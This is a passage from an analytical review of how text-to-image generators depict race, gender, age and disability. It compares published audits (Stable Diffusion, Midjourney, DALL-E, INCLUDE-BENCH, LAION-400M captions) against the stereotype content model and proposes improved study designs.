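Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) supplied the missing counts in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*. (This Wu is not the one who reviewed gender evaluations.) They gave similar prompts to Stable Diffusion 1.5 (October 2022), 2.1 (December 2022) and XL (July 2023), and generated 50 pictures per prompt with each version. Two programs, FairFace and DeepFace, sorted the faces into six racial groups, and two people labelled the faces on which the programs disagreed. The table shows the largest group for each prompt and its share of the pictures.

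| Prompt | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thug" | Black, 98.0% | Black, 79.5% | Black, 86.0% |
| "terrorist" | Middle Eastern, 82.0% | Middle Eastern, 66.7% | Middle Eastern, 66.7% |
| "person stealing" | Black, 70.5% | Black, 38.7% | Black, 42.5% |
| "poor person" | Black, 46.8% | Black, 57.1% | Asian, 70.5% |
| "illegal person" | Latino, 89.6% | Black, 62.8% | Asian, 67.3% |
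| "emotional person" | White, 63.0% | White, 84.6% | White, 75.0% |
| "attractive person" | White, 72.0% | White, 73.7% | White, 68.8% |
| "seductive person" | White, 85.7% | White, 96.4% | Asian, 77.1% |

"Thug", "terrorist" and "person stealing" each stayed linked to the same group across model versions, although the link between stealing and Black people weakened. The link for "poor person" shifted from Black to Asian people, and the link for "illegal person" shifted from Latino to Black to Asian people. These changes are much too large to be due to chance. Version 1.5 drew no Asian people for "illegal person", and only 25.5 percent of the people it drew for "poor person" were Asian.

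White people hardly ever appeared for any of the five negative descriptions. Their share for "poor person" was never more than about 2 percent. The claim that Stable Diffusion could not separate poverty from Blackness was therefore out of date by the XL version, which instead linked poverty to a different non-white group.

Wu and colleagues suspect that XL's developers added training pictures that show Asian people in stereotyped ways, but they could not check because the developers have not disclosed the data. The results for two low-paid jobs are consistent with this explanation, since 68.1 percent of XL's taxi drivers and 73.5 percent of its housekeepers were Asian. But XL also shifted toward Asian people for "seductive person", which has nothing to do with poverty or crime. Some of the change may therefore reflect a general increase in Asian faces, which a plain "person" prompt would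 have revealed. The increase can't have been uniform, since XL still drew mostly white people for "attractive" and "emotional".

The two programs agreed on the race of only 56 percent of the faces, which is a serious weakness. The exact figures for "terrorist", and for "illegal person" in version 1.5, are uncertain because Latino and Middle Eastern faces are among the hardest to classify. The figures for "thug" and for XL's poor people are more reliable.

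These figures also measure race, not skin tone. Nearly all of the people produced for "thug" were Black in all three versions, so that word did produce darker-skinned people. But a face that the software classifies as Asian may be light or dark, so the XL figures don't show whether the poor people it produced had darker skin than the others.

Newer generators may treat the same labels differently. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux drew the terrorist in a mask, which hides the person's ethnicity. It also reports that they showed less bias for "thug" than Stable Diffusion XL, whose four pictures all showed Black faces in the style of police photographs. Four pictures are too few to estimate a percentage. A larger audit would also need to account for the masks, because if a generator hides most of its terrorists'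 faces, the few that remain visible may not be typical.

### Cruel, dishonest and selfish people

Kwon and colleagues found almost the opposite with trait words. Between 7 and 10 April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Grok, Midjourney and Gemini for pictures. They were studying ugliness rather than hostility, so they had ChatGPT list 15 words associated with "ugly", repeated this 12 times, and kept the 13 words that came up at least four times. Nine of them describe character or manner: arrogant, bitter, cruel, dishonest, harsh, intolerant, neglectful, selfish and unpleasant. The other four (distorted, grotesque, asymmetrical and decaying) describe appearance or condition. The study included neither "threatening" nor "friendly".

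Each word or its opposite went into three prompts, and each of the four systems generated four pictures per prompt. That gives 16 pictures per prompt and 208 per set, or 624 in all.

| Set | Example of the prompt | Race of the people shown |
|---|---|---|
| A: the negative word alone | "Draw a cruel person" | 14 people of colour among all 208 pictures; at least 10 of 16 white for 12 of the 13 words |
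| B: the opposite word | "Draw a kind person" | White majority for 7 words; fewer than half white for the other 6 |
| C: the negative word plus ugliness | "Within the context of ugliness (however you define it), draw a cruel person" | Similar to set A; all 16 white for "cruel", "intolerant" and "selfish" |

Every cruel, intolerant and selfish person in set C was white. This is the most striking result, but that set's prompt also mentioned ugliness, so set A is better evidence about what the trait words do. People of colour made up less than 7 percent of the people in set A. Most of the rest were white, and the researchers could not identify the ethnicity of some, particularly in the pictures prompted with "decaying".

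In set B, fewer than half of the people were white for "humble", "sweet", "kind", "tolerant", "selfless" and "aesthetic". White people remained the majority for "honest", "gentle", "attentive", "pleasant", "perfect", "symmetrical" and "recovering". So only some of the words for warmth produced an ethnically varied group of people. A more varied group isn't necessarily darker-skinned. Asian people were the most common people of colour in all three sets, and Kwon and colleagues recorded ethnicity, not skin tone.

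The theory predicts gender much better than race in the same pictures. At least 15 of the 16 people shown for each of "arrogant", "intolerant" and "unpleasant" were men, while "kind", "sweet", "gentle" and "pleasant" each produced more women than men. The ratings correctly predict more women for kind words, but they also predict more white people relative to Black people for those words, and there was no sign of that in the race results.

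Kwon and colleagues labelled the pictures themselves, knowing which prompts they had used. They had no plain "person" prompt, so their study can't show whether hostile words added white people or kind words removed them. If the 2025 systems had the same white default that Balestri later measured in Gemini and GPT, set A may just be their usual output, and the kind words may be the only ones that had an effect.

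Two earlier results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues did measure a baseline and found that "disgusted" greatly increased the share of white people, although the word describes an emotion rather than a trait. Fraser and colleagues found that two of the 2022 generators produced lighter skin for "threatening" than for kind words.

Balestri cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which Stable Diffusion associated lighter skin with positive words. That study tested the general link between skin tone and pleasantness, not who appears when a prompt asks for a cruel person.

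*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested positive, negative and neutral descriptions of people's looks in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite. Sixty raters judged 1,200 pictures, 86.5 percent of which showed lighter skin. The tone of the description had a statistically significant effect, but negative words did not simply darken the skin. Neutral descriptions of women produced the lightest skin. Positive descriptions of men and of non-binary people produced skin less than half a step darker on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. The prompts always stated a gender and described features such as eyes and hair, so the results are only indirect evidence about hostility.

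### White helpers

If hostile labels produce people of colour, benevolent labels might produce white people, and pictures of aid work suggest that they do. In December 2025, The Guardian's *Google's AI Nano Banana Pro accused of generating racialised 'white saviour' visuals* described a test with the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa". Out of tens of attempts, all but two produced a white woman surrounded by Black children. Many of the pictures had grass-roofed huts in the background, and some had unrequested logos of large charities.

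The logos suggest that the generator learned this combination of words from charities' publicity, where a white volunteer among Black children is a familiar picture. Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024), in *The elephant in the room*, give a similar account of Midjourney 5.1. Their prompt "doctors help children in Africa" produced white-saviour scenes, and one picture in which the doctor was an elephant. They trace such images to decades of films, tourist advertising and humanitarian photography. They did not examine Midjourney's training data, but the elephant makes more sense as a mixture of two common kinds of picture of Africa, the aid scene and the wildlife scene, than as a stereotype about who is kind.

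Stock-photo sites now sell AI-generated pictures of the same kind. e-mc2.gr's *AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images being used by aid agencies* mentions one on Adobe's site that shows a white volunteer treating Black children. Its caption gives the race of both the volunteer and the children, so the picture doesn't show what a generator would produce if the prompt didn't specify race. But developers who train on such pictures and captions would strengthen the association in their models.

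The volunteer in Nano Banana Pro's pictures is a white woman, which matches two firm predictions of the theory, that warm people will more often be women and more often be white than Black. But Google's systems may draw white women by default, regardless of warmth, as the earlier one that Balestri tested mostly did. If so, "in Africa" changed the children and the scenery but not the adult. Auditors could test this by asking for "a person with children in Africa" or "a thief robs children in Africa". If the thief is also a white woman, warmth does not explain the volunteer's colour.

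### Warmth alone gets one row wrong

The clearest results for each kind of prompt form a cross:

| Kind of prompt | Hostile | Benevolent |
|---|---|---|
| Role label | "thug": 98 percent Black in Stable Diffusion 1.5 | "volunteer", in an African scene: nearly always a white woman in Nano Banana Pro |
| Trait word | "cruel", "selfish": mostly white people in four systems | "kind", "selfless": fewer than half white in the same systems |

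When prompts use role labels, the hostile person is Black and the kind one is white, but when they use trait words, the hostile person is usually white and the kind one often isn't. The hostile person is described as less warm in both cases, so a theory that predicts skin colour from warmth alone must predict the same difference in both and will be wrong about one of them.

The survey ratings of whole groups would not have predicted how strong the result for "thug" was. That result is closer to the narrower stereotype of the Black criminal, which "thug" seems to evoke and "threatening" apparently does not.

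No single study has found the cross; it appears only when results from different studies are combined. Its two rows come from different generators, and the results in the top row also come from different years. The pattern could have a less interesting explanation, which is worth considering before anyone builds a theory on it.

### Different generators, or different words?

Image generators differ in the skin tones and races they produce from the same prompts. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, tested three recent generators with prompts that hinted at race through places, jobs and surnames. Imagen 4 Fast produced white people more often than the other two generators did, and gave people lighter, more uniform skin. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo produced the widest range of skin tones, although its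 mix of races was the furthest from census figures. If "thug" in Stable Diffusion and "cruel" in ChatGPT produce different skin tones, the difference could therefore be due more to the systems than to the words.

But one comparison holds the generator constant. Fraser and colleagues tested "threatening" on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version in which Wu and colleagues found that 98 percent of pictured thugs were Black. In Fraser's test, "threatening" contributed to hostile people being lighter-skinned than kind ones. Twelve pictures per word are too few to detect a small effect, but enough to rule out anything like 98 percent. The prompts had different templates, but it is hard to see how that could turn a nearly all-Black set of people into a mostly light-skinned one, so the choice of word must matter a great deal.

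Alternatively, developers may correct the results for only some words. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL-E showed a range of skin tones for occupations, which they attribute to OpenAI's safeguards, but that other stereotypes remained. Kwon and colleagues suspect that developers trained their systems to show minorities favourably, so unflattering words produced images of white men instead. This would explain why "kind" produced more varied people than "cruel", even if the systems had learned no link between cruelty and whiteness.

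Rewriting a prompt can have an effect that large. In the 2025 study of prompt modifiers, the "thug" prompt produced four Black faces, but after the language model Mistral rewrote it, it produced four white men. ChatGPT's rewrite produced a woman in gang-like clothes, a biker, a masked graffiti sprayer and a hooded man in an alley. So a user of a commercial product that rewrites prompts may see a white thug even if the underlying generator still associates the word with Black men.

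However, correction can't easily explain the results from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Wu and colleagues note that its creators acknowledged bias in their models but did not fix these stereotypes in later versions. Anyone can also run the model directly, without a company's software rewriting the prompt. Yet "threatening" and "dishonest" produced lighter skin than their opposites. Correction may have widened the skin-tone gap between kind and cruel people in 2025, but a similar gap existed without it.

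The remaining explanation is the words themselves. People rarely use "thug" or "terrorist" for everyone who is violent. American media often use these words for particular groups, so the accompanying pictures are likely to show those groups. The police-style portraits of thugs and the beards on white terrorists suggest that the models associate each label with a whole kind of photograph, including the person's race. "Cruel" could describe a king, a stepmother or a guard, so it is less closely tied to one kind of picture.

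Trait words can have standard images too. Kwon and colleagues often saw formal clothes on arrogant and dishonest people, while the opposite words produced mostly casual clothes in every case. The dishonest people in suits may be crooked businessmen or politicians, whom films and news photographs often show as white. If so, the kind of person a word usually appears with matters more than whether the word is a noun or an adjective.

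Status may be part of that difference. Bianchi and colleagues' hostile labels refer to street crime, terrorism and illegal residence, not to powerful wrongdoers such as tyrants or embezzlers. Stable Diffusion also made cooks less white than chefs, and in 2022 all three generators that Fraser and colleagues tested drew darker-skinned men for "poor". Generators might therefore show hostile people of low status as people of colour and hostile people of high status as white. The stereotype content model can partly accommodate this, because it separates cold, incompetent groups from cold, competent ones. But, as with "poor", the survey ratings don't explain the darker skin. Status also can't explain all the trait results, because most of the hostile words in the 2025 study produced people in casual clothes.

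### A test that could separate the explanations

A better study would put trait words and role labels through the same generators, in the same template, alongside "a person". Survey respondents would first rate the words for warmth and status, so that researchers could match a label with a trait that is equally cold. If D stands for the odds that a prompt produces a darker-skinned person, the quantity to measure is:

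(D for "thug" ÷ D for "volunteer") ÷ (D for "cruel" ÷ D for "kind")

If these words were well matched and skin tone depended on warmth alone, the result would be close to 1. If darker-skinned people instead made up 80 percent of the thugs, 5 percent of the volunteers, 5 percent of the cruel people and 20 percent of the kind ones, the first ratio would be 76, the second 0.21, and the result about 360. The baseline cancels out of this calculation, but researchers would still need it to see which of the four words had changed the share of darker-skinned people.

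The choice of labels matters most. "Gang member", "skinhead" and "mafia boss" are all hostile nouns, but people usually picture different groups for them. If being a hostile label is enough to produce darker skin, all three should do so. If systems instead show the group people usually picture for each label, the skinhead and the mafia boss should be white.Prompting for "a thuggish person" would also help because it turns the label "thug" into an adjective while keeping most of its associations. To test status, researchers could compare "a tyrant" and "an embezzler" with "a mugger".

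*GLEaN* (2026) shows that a study of this size is practical. It covers 40 role labels with more than 1,000 pictures each, and software estimates the gender, skin tone, age and emotion of the person in each picture. The labels include gang members, felons, drug dealers and inmates, as well as volunteers, philanthropists and social workers. They also include homeless people and welfare recipients, whom survey respondents rated as cold and incompetent, and cold, high-status labels such as "a capitalist" and "a trust-funder". Adding "a person" and a few dozen trait words would make the same method a direct test. *GLEaN* also blends the pictures for each label into a single face, which is easy to grasp but unsuitable here, because a mixture of light-skinned and dark-skinned people would look like a medium-toned person.

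To isolate the effect of correction, researchers could run an openly available generator with the original prompts and again with prompts rewritten by a language model. If the people generated for "kind" become more varied only after rewriting, the language model is responsible. Researchers should also count masked and hidden faces separately for each word, because if terrorists' faces are covered much more often than volunteers', the images will provide far more evidence about volunteers' skin tone.

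## Are older and disabled people shown as warm but less competent?

Older and disabled people are the standard examples of mixed stereotypes, because survey respondents rate them as warm but not very competent. The textbook chapter from W. W. Norton shows the same pattern in a representative sample of American adults, so the result doesn't depend on the students in the 2002 surveys. If generators have the same stereotype, the older and disabled people they draw should look friendly but not very capable. Some studies find friendlier expressions on older people. The largest study of disability found low scores on both warmth and competence, but the way it measured warmth makes this finding hard to interpret.

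### How people see disability and old age

The review *Disabled joy is resistance* points out that much of the evidence for the "warm but incompetent" stereotype comes from studies of wheelchair users, whom researchers often treated as typical of all disabled people. Canton, Hedley and Spoor (2023) compared types of impairment and found that pity was the emotion people most often associated with them. The team collected the data from Mechanical Turk workers in 2017 (data released by Hedley and Spoor, 2021).

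Stereotypes of other disabilities differ somewhat. Granjon and colleagues (2024) found that people see those with invisible disabilities as less warm but more competent than those with visible ones. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found larger differences between mental conditions. People tend to see someone with psychotic symptoms as hostile and incompetent, but someone with a neurocognitive condition as warm and incompetent. The theory's prediction for "a disabled person" therefore depends on which disability the generator draws.

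Respondents may also be reluctant to call disabled people cold, so psychologists use implicit measures, which infer associations from how quickly people respond. In a priming experiment, for example, participants see something related to disability and then react to a trait word, and a faster reaction suggests a closer association. In 2012, Rohmer and Louvet used implicit measures and found that people associated disability with less warmth as well as less competence. In *Implicit stereotyping against people with disability* (2018), they ran three priming experiments, expecting a work setting to bring out the link with incompetence. Implicit studies don't all agree, and people could be quick to associate disability with unpleasant words because they think of illness or pain rather than bad intentions.

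Older people are rated clearly higher on warmth than on competence, but not as incompetent. In *Affective and Cognitive Orientations in Intergroup Perception*, where ratings above zero were favourable, the elderly averaged 1.60 on warmth and 0.79 on competence. Middle-class people scored 1.80 on warmth and 2.38 on competence, and German people 0.59 and 3.04. Only groups like the homeless, at −1.50, scored below zero on competence.

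"The elderly" also covers several stereotypes. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), a study of stories written by language models, lists some that psychologists have identified, including the "perfect grandparent", the "golden ager", the "recluse" and the "severely impaired". It also distinguishes pity for older people from hostile ageism, which treats them as a burden. An image generator could learn any of these stereotypes, and only some are warm.

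### INCLUDE-BENCH

In *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) introduced INCLUDE-BENCH, the first large benchmark of disability stereotypes in generated images. They gave 352 prompts to 17 generators: 15 open ones, Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini. Each generator made 20 images per prompt, for a total of 119,680.

The prompts describe a person either with no stated impairment or as "disabled", "impaired", "mobility impaired", "blind", "deaf", "deafblind" or "mute". Eight prompts contain only one of these descriptions, such as "Photo of a disabled Person". Another 96 add a gender, age or race, 96 add a setting such as a museum, and 152 add an activity such as reading a book. Software then cropped each picture to the largest person in it to reduce the influence of the background.

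All 17 generators mostly drew wheelchairs for "disabled" and "mobility impaired". Tian and colleagues found the same default in Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3. They used CLIP to compare the pictures for "a person with a disability" with those for specific disabilities. In Stable Diffusion XL, the average similarity was 0.90 for mobility impairment, 0.82 for deafness and 0.81 for blindness.

The disabled people were also much older. The table shows how often four kinds of people appeared in INCLUDE-BENCH, compared with the prompts with no impairment. A value of 2 means twice as often.

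| People shown | "disabled" | "mobility impaired" | "deaf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older white women | 11.40 | 19.62 | 3.16 |
| Older white men | 7.50 | 9.37 | 2.91 |
| Young white men | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Young white women | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.72 |

The largest ratios are so high partly because older people rarely appear when the prompt mentions no impairment. Even so, anyone who compares disabled and non-disabled people in these pictures is also comparing older and younger people.

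### The warmth and competence score

Lichtenberg and colleagues scored every picture for warmth and competence with CLIP, which gives a picture and a phrase that fit each other similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. The warmth score takes three steps:

1. Average the embeddings of warm phrases, with words such as "trustworthy" and "friendly". Do the same for cold ones, such as "cold" and "selfish".
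2. Subtract the cold average from the warm one and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction that runs from cold to warm.
3. Multiply each number in the picture's embedding by the matching number in the direction, and add up the products. A higher total means a warmer picture.

For example, suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with a warm average of (0.6, 0.5) and a cold average of (0.2, 0.2). The difference is (0.4, 0.3), which has length 0.5, so the direction is (0.8, 0.6). A picture at (0.9, 0.4) scores 0.72 + 0.24 = 0.96, and one at (0.4, 0.9) scores 0.32 + 0.54 = 0.86, so the first picture is warmer by this CLIP score. Zero doesn't mean neutral on this scale, so the scores are only useful for comparing pictures. The competence score works the same way, but compares words such as "confident" and "smart" with words such as "lazy" and "ignorant".

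Pictures for "disabled", "impaired" and "mobility impaired" scored lowest on both warmth and competence, especially when the prompt gave no setting or activity. The surveys predict the low competence but not the low warmth. Pictures of people with no stated impairment scored highest on competence. Their lead on warmth was less stable, because adding a setting or activity lowered their warmth scores and raised those of the three lowest groups.

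The four sensory labels fell in between. Of these, "deaf" scored highest on warmth and "mute" lowest. Lichtenberg and colleagues were surprised that sensory disabilities scored higher than mobility impairment on warmth as well as competence, since Granjon's results suggest that less visible disabilities should seem less warm. One possible reason is that the generators often failed to show the disability. Many of the people drawn for "deaf" looked much like those drawn for no impairment, which may be why the two groups' scores were also more alike.

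### Scoring pictures with a model that has its own stereotypes

The scores can't show whether the stereotype is in the pictures or in CLIP. Like the generators, CLIP was trained on captioned pictures from the web. If those captions seldom describe wheelchair users as friendly or smart, CLIP may give any picture with a wheelchair a low score, whatever the person's expression. A generator that produced pictures of cheerful, capable wheelchair users would still appear to have a negative stereotype. Some of the 17 generators also share parts with the scorer. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the same version of CLIP to encode its prompts.

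The method worked reasonably well in its original form, which scored text rather than images. *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* (Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2021) applied it to words that people had given as stereotypes of various groups. It classified about 85 percent of test words correctly on each dimension, and put 67 percent of 24 groups in the quadrant that psychological surveys predicted. Before scoring the groups, the researchers removed words such as "black" and "white", because the embeddings could carry racial bias. INCLUDE-BENCH can't remove a wheelchair in the same way, because it is part of the picture being scored.

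The warmth and competence scores also overlap somewhat. "Friendly" and "smart" are both compliments, "selfish" and "lazy" are both insults, and the formula doesn't remove what they have in common, so a picture that CLIP associates with anything unpleasant could score low on both dimensions. The 2021 word list, which Lichtenberg and colleagues adapted, also counts "inactive" as a sign of low competence. If they kept that word, a picture of a person in a wheelchair could get a lower competence score because the person is sitting. This might help explain why adding an activity raised competence scores the most.

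Low warmth scores could even come from pictures that fit the theory. Earlier studies found that generators often draw disabled people as sad or lonely, and CLIP would probably rate a sad face as less warm than a smiling one because it looks less friendly. But warmth in the theory is about intentions, and a sad person needn't seem ill-intentioned. In the theory, people also pity groups they see as warm and incompetent, and a picture meant to arouse pity may well show someone sad.

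Human raters could help to settle this, because their judgements of a picture's mood don't always match those made by software. Tian and colleagues used one program to describe pictures of people with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder, and another to classify the descriptions. This method classified the overall mood as negative in 99.3 percent of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures and 88.0 percent of DALL-E 3's. But three people comparing pairs of pictures chose DALL-E 3's as the more negative in 66 of 93 judgements. The three often disagreed with one another, so this is weak evidence about which generator's pictures are more negative. The human and software ratings agreed on a larger difference, that pictures of mental disorders were more negative than pictures of physical and sensory disabilities.

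Raters in *Evaluations of People Depicted With Facial Disfigurement* (2012) judged people shown as wheelchair users more favourably than people shown with no disability, and people with facial disfigurements less favourably. Politeness may have influenced the ratings, since the raters thought social norms were stricter about discrimination against wheelchair users. Still, the ratings show that viewers don't necessarily see a person pictured in a wheelchair as cold.

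A simple check would be to have CLIP score photographs of the same people, with the same expressions, in a wheelchair and in an ordinary chair. Any difference in the scores would come from CLIP. Lichtenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their software has its own biases, and plan a further evaluation centred on disabled people.

### Do the scores reflect real stereotypes?

Lichtenberg and colleagues conclude that generators reproduce real-world stereotypes of disability. This is plausible for competence, where explicit ratings, implicit measures and the CLIP scores all agree. For warmth, the CLIP scores match the implicit results but contradict the explicit ones. The researchers suggest that people may hide negative views on questionnaires, which a generator trained on pictures and captions would not do.

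That could be true, but it makes the conclusion hard to disprove. The low warmth scores match the implicit measures, and high scores would have matched the surveys, so either result could be taken as evidence of a real stereotype. The stereotype content model predicts high warmth for disabled people, so the low scores, taken at face value, are evidence against that prediction.

INCLUDE-BENCH also names the group, as the surveys did, whereas a prompt such as "a friendly person" doesn't specify one. A generator could make every disabled person it draws look friendly and still almost never draw a disabled person when asked for "a friendly person".

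Suppose 1 in 1,000 pictures of "a person" shows a visible disability, and that pictures of disabled people are twice as likely as others to fit the word "friendly". About 2 in 1,000 pictures of "a friendly person" would then show a disability. Researchers would need more than 23,000 pictures per prompt to detect that change reliably. Naming the group in the prompt takes far fewer pictures, but it doesn't test the predictions about who appears for "friendly" and "threatening". Fraser and colleagues can't test those predictions for disability with their 2022 pictures, because they labelled only gender, skin tone and age.

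### How generators draw older people

One advantage of studying age is that researchers can compare older people's expressions with younger people's. Allen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AGE BIAS IN ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE (AI)*, used software to analyse 456 Midjourney pictures of an "old person" or a "young person". The older people smiled more often, and the researchers concluded that the pictures matched the stereotype content model.

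In *Biases in an artificial intelligence image-generator's depictions of healthy aging and Alzheimer's*, Osinga, Jintaganon and colleagues (2025) had four people label 1,056 portraits from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 6 without knowing the prompts. They compared portraits of older people and people with dementia against a control group whose prompts gave no age. In *Age does matter*, Linares-Lanzman, Carbonell Mateo and colleagues (2026) gave Midjourney 6.1 prompts for 91 everyday activities, each with "a person" and "an older person", and generated 728 pictures for each wording. They used a program called LLaVA to label the emotions and Midjourney's own tool to describe each picture.

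| Study | Generator | What was measured | Older people | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and colleagues | Midjourney | Smiling | 16% | 6% |
| Osinga and colleagues | DALL-E 3 | Positive expression | 36.9% | 12.4% |
| Osinga and colleagues | Midjourney 6 | Negative expression | 12.8% | 7.5% |
| Linares-Lanzman and colleagues | Midjourney 6.1 | Positive emotion (LLaVA) | 25% | 46% |
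| Linares-Lanzman and colleagues | Midjourney 6.1 | Uses of "smiling" in descriptions | 134 | 76 |

The DALL-E 3 result is the best evidence for warmth, because the difference is large and the labellers didn't know the prompts. The Midjourney results depend on the version and the measure. In the last two rows, which cover the same pictures, LLaVA found fewer positive emotions on older people, but the descriptions mentioned them smiling more often. Framing may explain some of this, because Midjourney tended to show older people's faces in close-up and younger people from behind, where a smile would be hidden.

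Martens, Virgin and colleagues (2025), in *Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images*, found no significant difference between the numbers of positive, neutral and negative expressions in DALL-E 2's pictures of older people. In their discussion, however, they describe negative expressions as predominant. They did not compare the pictures with ones of younger people, and their prompts included "frail older adult" and "dementia".

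In DALL-E 3's portraits, 34.2 percent of people with dementia had a negative expression, compared with 4.7 percent of other older people. A generator can therefore show older people as cheerful but people with dementia as unhappy, much as psychologists find that people hold separate stereotypes of the grandparent and the severely impaired.

The evidence that older people look less competent is weaker. Allen and colleagues report that 56 percent of the older people wore glasses, compared with 12 percent of the younger ones, and that the older people's pictures were darker and less sharp. None of these differences measures ability. Linares-Lanzman and colleagues describe the older people as slightly hunched and more passive, which is closer to the stereotype, but they didn't count how often this happened.

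Osinga and colleagues recorded 88 of DALL-E 3's 190 older people as sitting, compared with 8 of 161 people in the control group. The labellers couldn't determine the posture of anyone else in the control group, and they recorded nobody in either group as standing. The figures may therefore show only that DALL-E 3 made older people's posture easier to see, not that it portrayed them as more passive.

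### Older faces for "friendly" and "competent"

High-communion words, including "friendly", produced younger people in two of the three generators tested in 2022, and in 2025 the hostile words used by Kwon and colleagues often produced middle-aged men. However, in DALL-E 3, positive expressions were about three times as common among older people as in the control group, so "a friendly person" should produce more older people if "friendly" requires only a smile. If 5 percent of the people drawn for "a person" were 65 or older, as Linares-Lanzman and colleagues found in Midjourney, older people would then make up about 14 percent of the friendly people.

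These results come from different systems, so they don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that the systems associate "friendly" with more than a smile. Good looks are one possibility, since Midjourney's descriptions used "attractive" or "beautiful" ten times for people drawn without a stated age and never for older people.

The nearest evidence on competence comes from prompts about work and technology. In *Designed to exclude?*, De Ninno, Melis and Belotti (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o for 108 pictures of daily activities, many of which involved technology. The pictures showed mostly young men. The few characters who seemed older were men in their forties or fifties, often with a paper book or an analogue radio. This fits a stereotype of older people as bad with technology, although most generators draw young people by default.

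Older people, or at least older men, appeared more often in pictures of professionals. In *The Digital Mirror*, 29.8 percent of the men and 15.6 percent of the women showed signs of ageing, and only 4 of 192 women had greying hair. The pictures of older women also tended to emphasise kindness through smiles. There was no baseline for age, so we can't tell whether the professions made people look older or younger than usual. But the gap between men and women suggests that a test of the word "competent" should count older men and older women separately, because the word could remove older women from the pictures but not older men.

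## Why do generators follow human stereotypes in some cases and not in others?

A stereotype can enter a generator, or disappear, when people write captions, when developers filter the pictures, when an encoder turns words into numbers, or when developers tune the system to please its users. Newer systems may add another stage, in which a language model interprets the prompt. Captions explain much of why some words produce images of men and others produce images of women, but they don't explain why "cruel" and "threatening" have tended to produce images of white people.

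### Captions leave out what seems obvious

Caption writers mention what they think is worth mentioning, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, examined COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions by human annotators. The annotators mentioned race 0.03 percent of the time for people who looked white and 0.54 percent of the time for people who looked Black, 18 times as often. When they did describe someone as white, the same caption mentioned a person of another race about a quarter of the time.

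Gender shows a similar pattern. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied captions in LAION, the web collection that Stable Diffusion learned from. The captions stated the gender of 68 percent of female mechanics but only 30 percent of male ones.

A prompt such as "a photo of the face of a mechanic" resembles the captions that don't state a gender. Suppose 20 of every 100 mechanics in the training pictures are women. If we set aside the pictures whose captions state a gender, 56 men and about 6 women remain, so women make up about 10 percent. A generator that faithfully reproduced that share would seem to have halved the share of women in the training pictures.

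For 62 occupations, Seshadri and colleagues measured how much further Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures were from an even mix of women and men than its training pictures were. The difference averaged 12.6 percentage points when they used all training captions that named the occupation, and 8.7 points when they excluded captions that stated a gender. It fell to 4.4 points when they also chose the captions most similar to the prompts. Most of the apparent exaggeration therefore came from using training pictures whose captions differed from the prompts.

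The same calculation for race gives almost no effect. At COCO's rates, captions don't mention race for more than 99 percent of both white and Black people, so excluding the people whose race is mentioned barely changes the racial mix. The imbalance in the pictures matters far more, since COCO has 7.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned ones. Captions elsewhere on the web may mention race more often.

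Caption writers may also leave out traits they expect, as Fraser and colleagues suggest. This could reverse a stereotype. Suppose again that people see 60 percent of women and 50 percent of men as friendly. If writers mention friendliness for 10 percent of the friendly women but 15 percent of the friendly men, because it seems more notable in a man, the word will accompany 6 percent of women and 7.5 percent of men. A generator trained on those captions would associate "friendly" more with men, even though the writers think women are friendlier. But neither caption study measured how often writers mention traits, so this is only a possibility.

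### Who appears with which words in LAION-400M

To trace biases back to the data, researchers need to know who is in the pictures. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million people in an open collection of web pictures. They had three vision-language models label a sample, then trained software on the labels the models agreed on and used it to label the rest. Two human annotators agreed with the software's race labels almost as often as they agreed with each other.

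The researchers then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. The table compares each group's share of the pictures whose captions contained those words with its share of the whole collection.

| Group | Change in share with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern people | +206% |
| Black people | +51% |
| Southeast Asian people | +20% |
| Latino people | +19% |
| South Asian people | +13% |
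| White people | −22% |
| East Asian people | −22% |

Captions were also negative in tone more often for pictures of men (33 percent) than for pictures of women (21 percent). These figures support the prediction that "threatening" will produce men. They also fit the Black faces that Stable Diffusion drew for "thug" and the Middle Eastern faces it drew for "terrorist", but not the lighter skin it drew for "threatening". One reason may be that crime words are closer in meaning to role labels like these than to trait words like "threatening".

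Girrbach and colleagues also tested how well the data predict a system's output. For each of more than 2,000 words for social categories, they compared the share of women in pictures whose captions used the word with the share in pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 generated for it, using 100 pictures per word. A linear fit explained 63 to 64 percent of the variation between words. For CLIP, the figure was 57 to 71 percent, depending on which faces they used. They summarise these results by saying that the data explain 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias.

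That figure means that words appearing with more women in the data usually produce more women in the output, not that the data cause 60 to 70 percent of the bias. The line would fit equally well if a generator raised the share of women by ten percentage points for every word, so the result describes differences between words rather than the baseline share of women.

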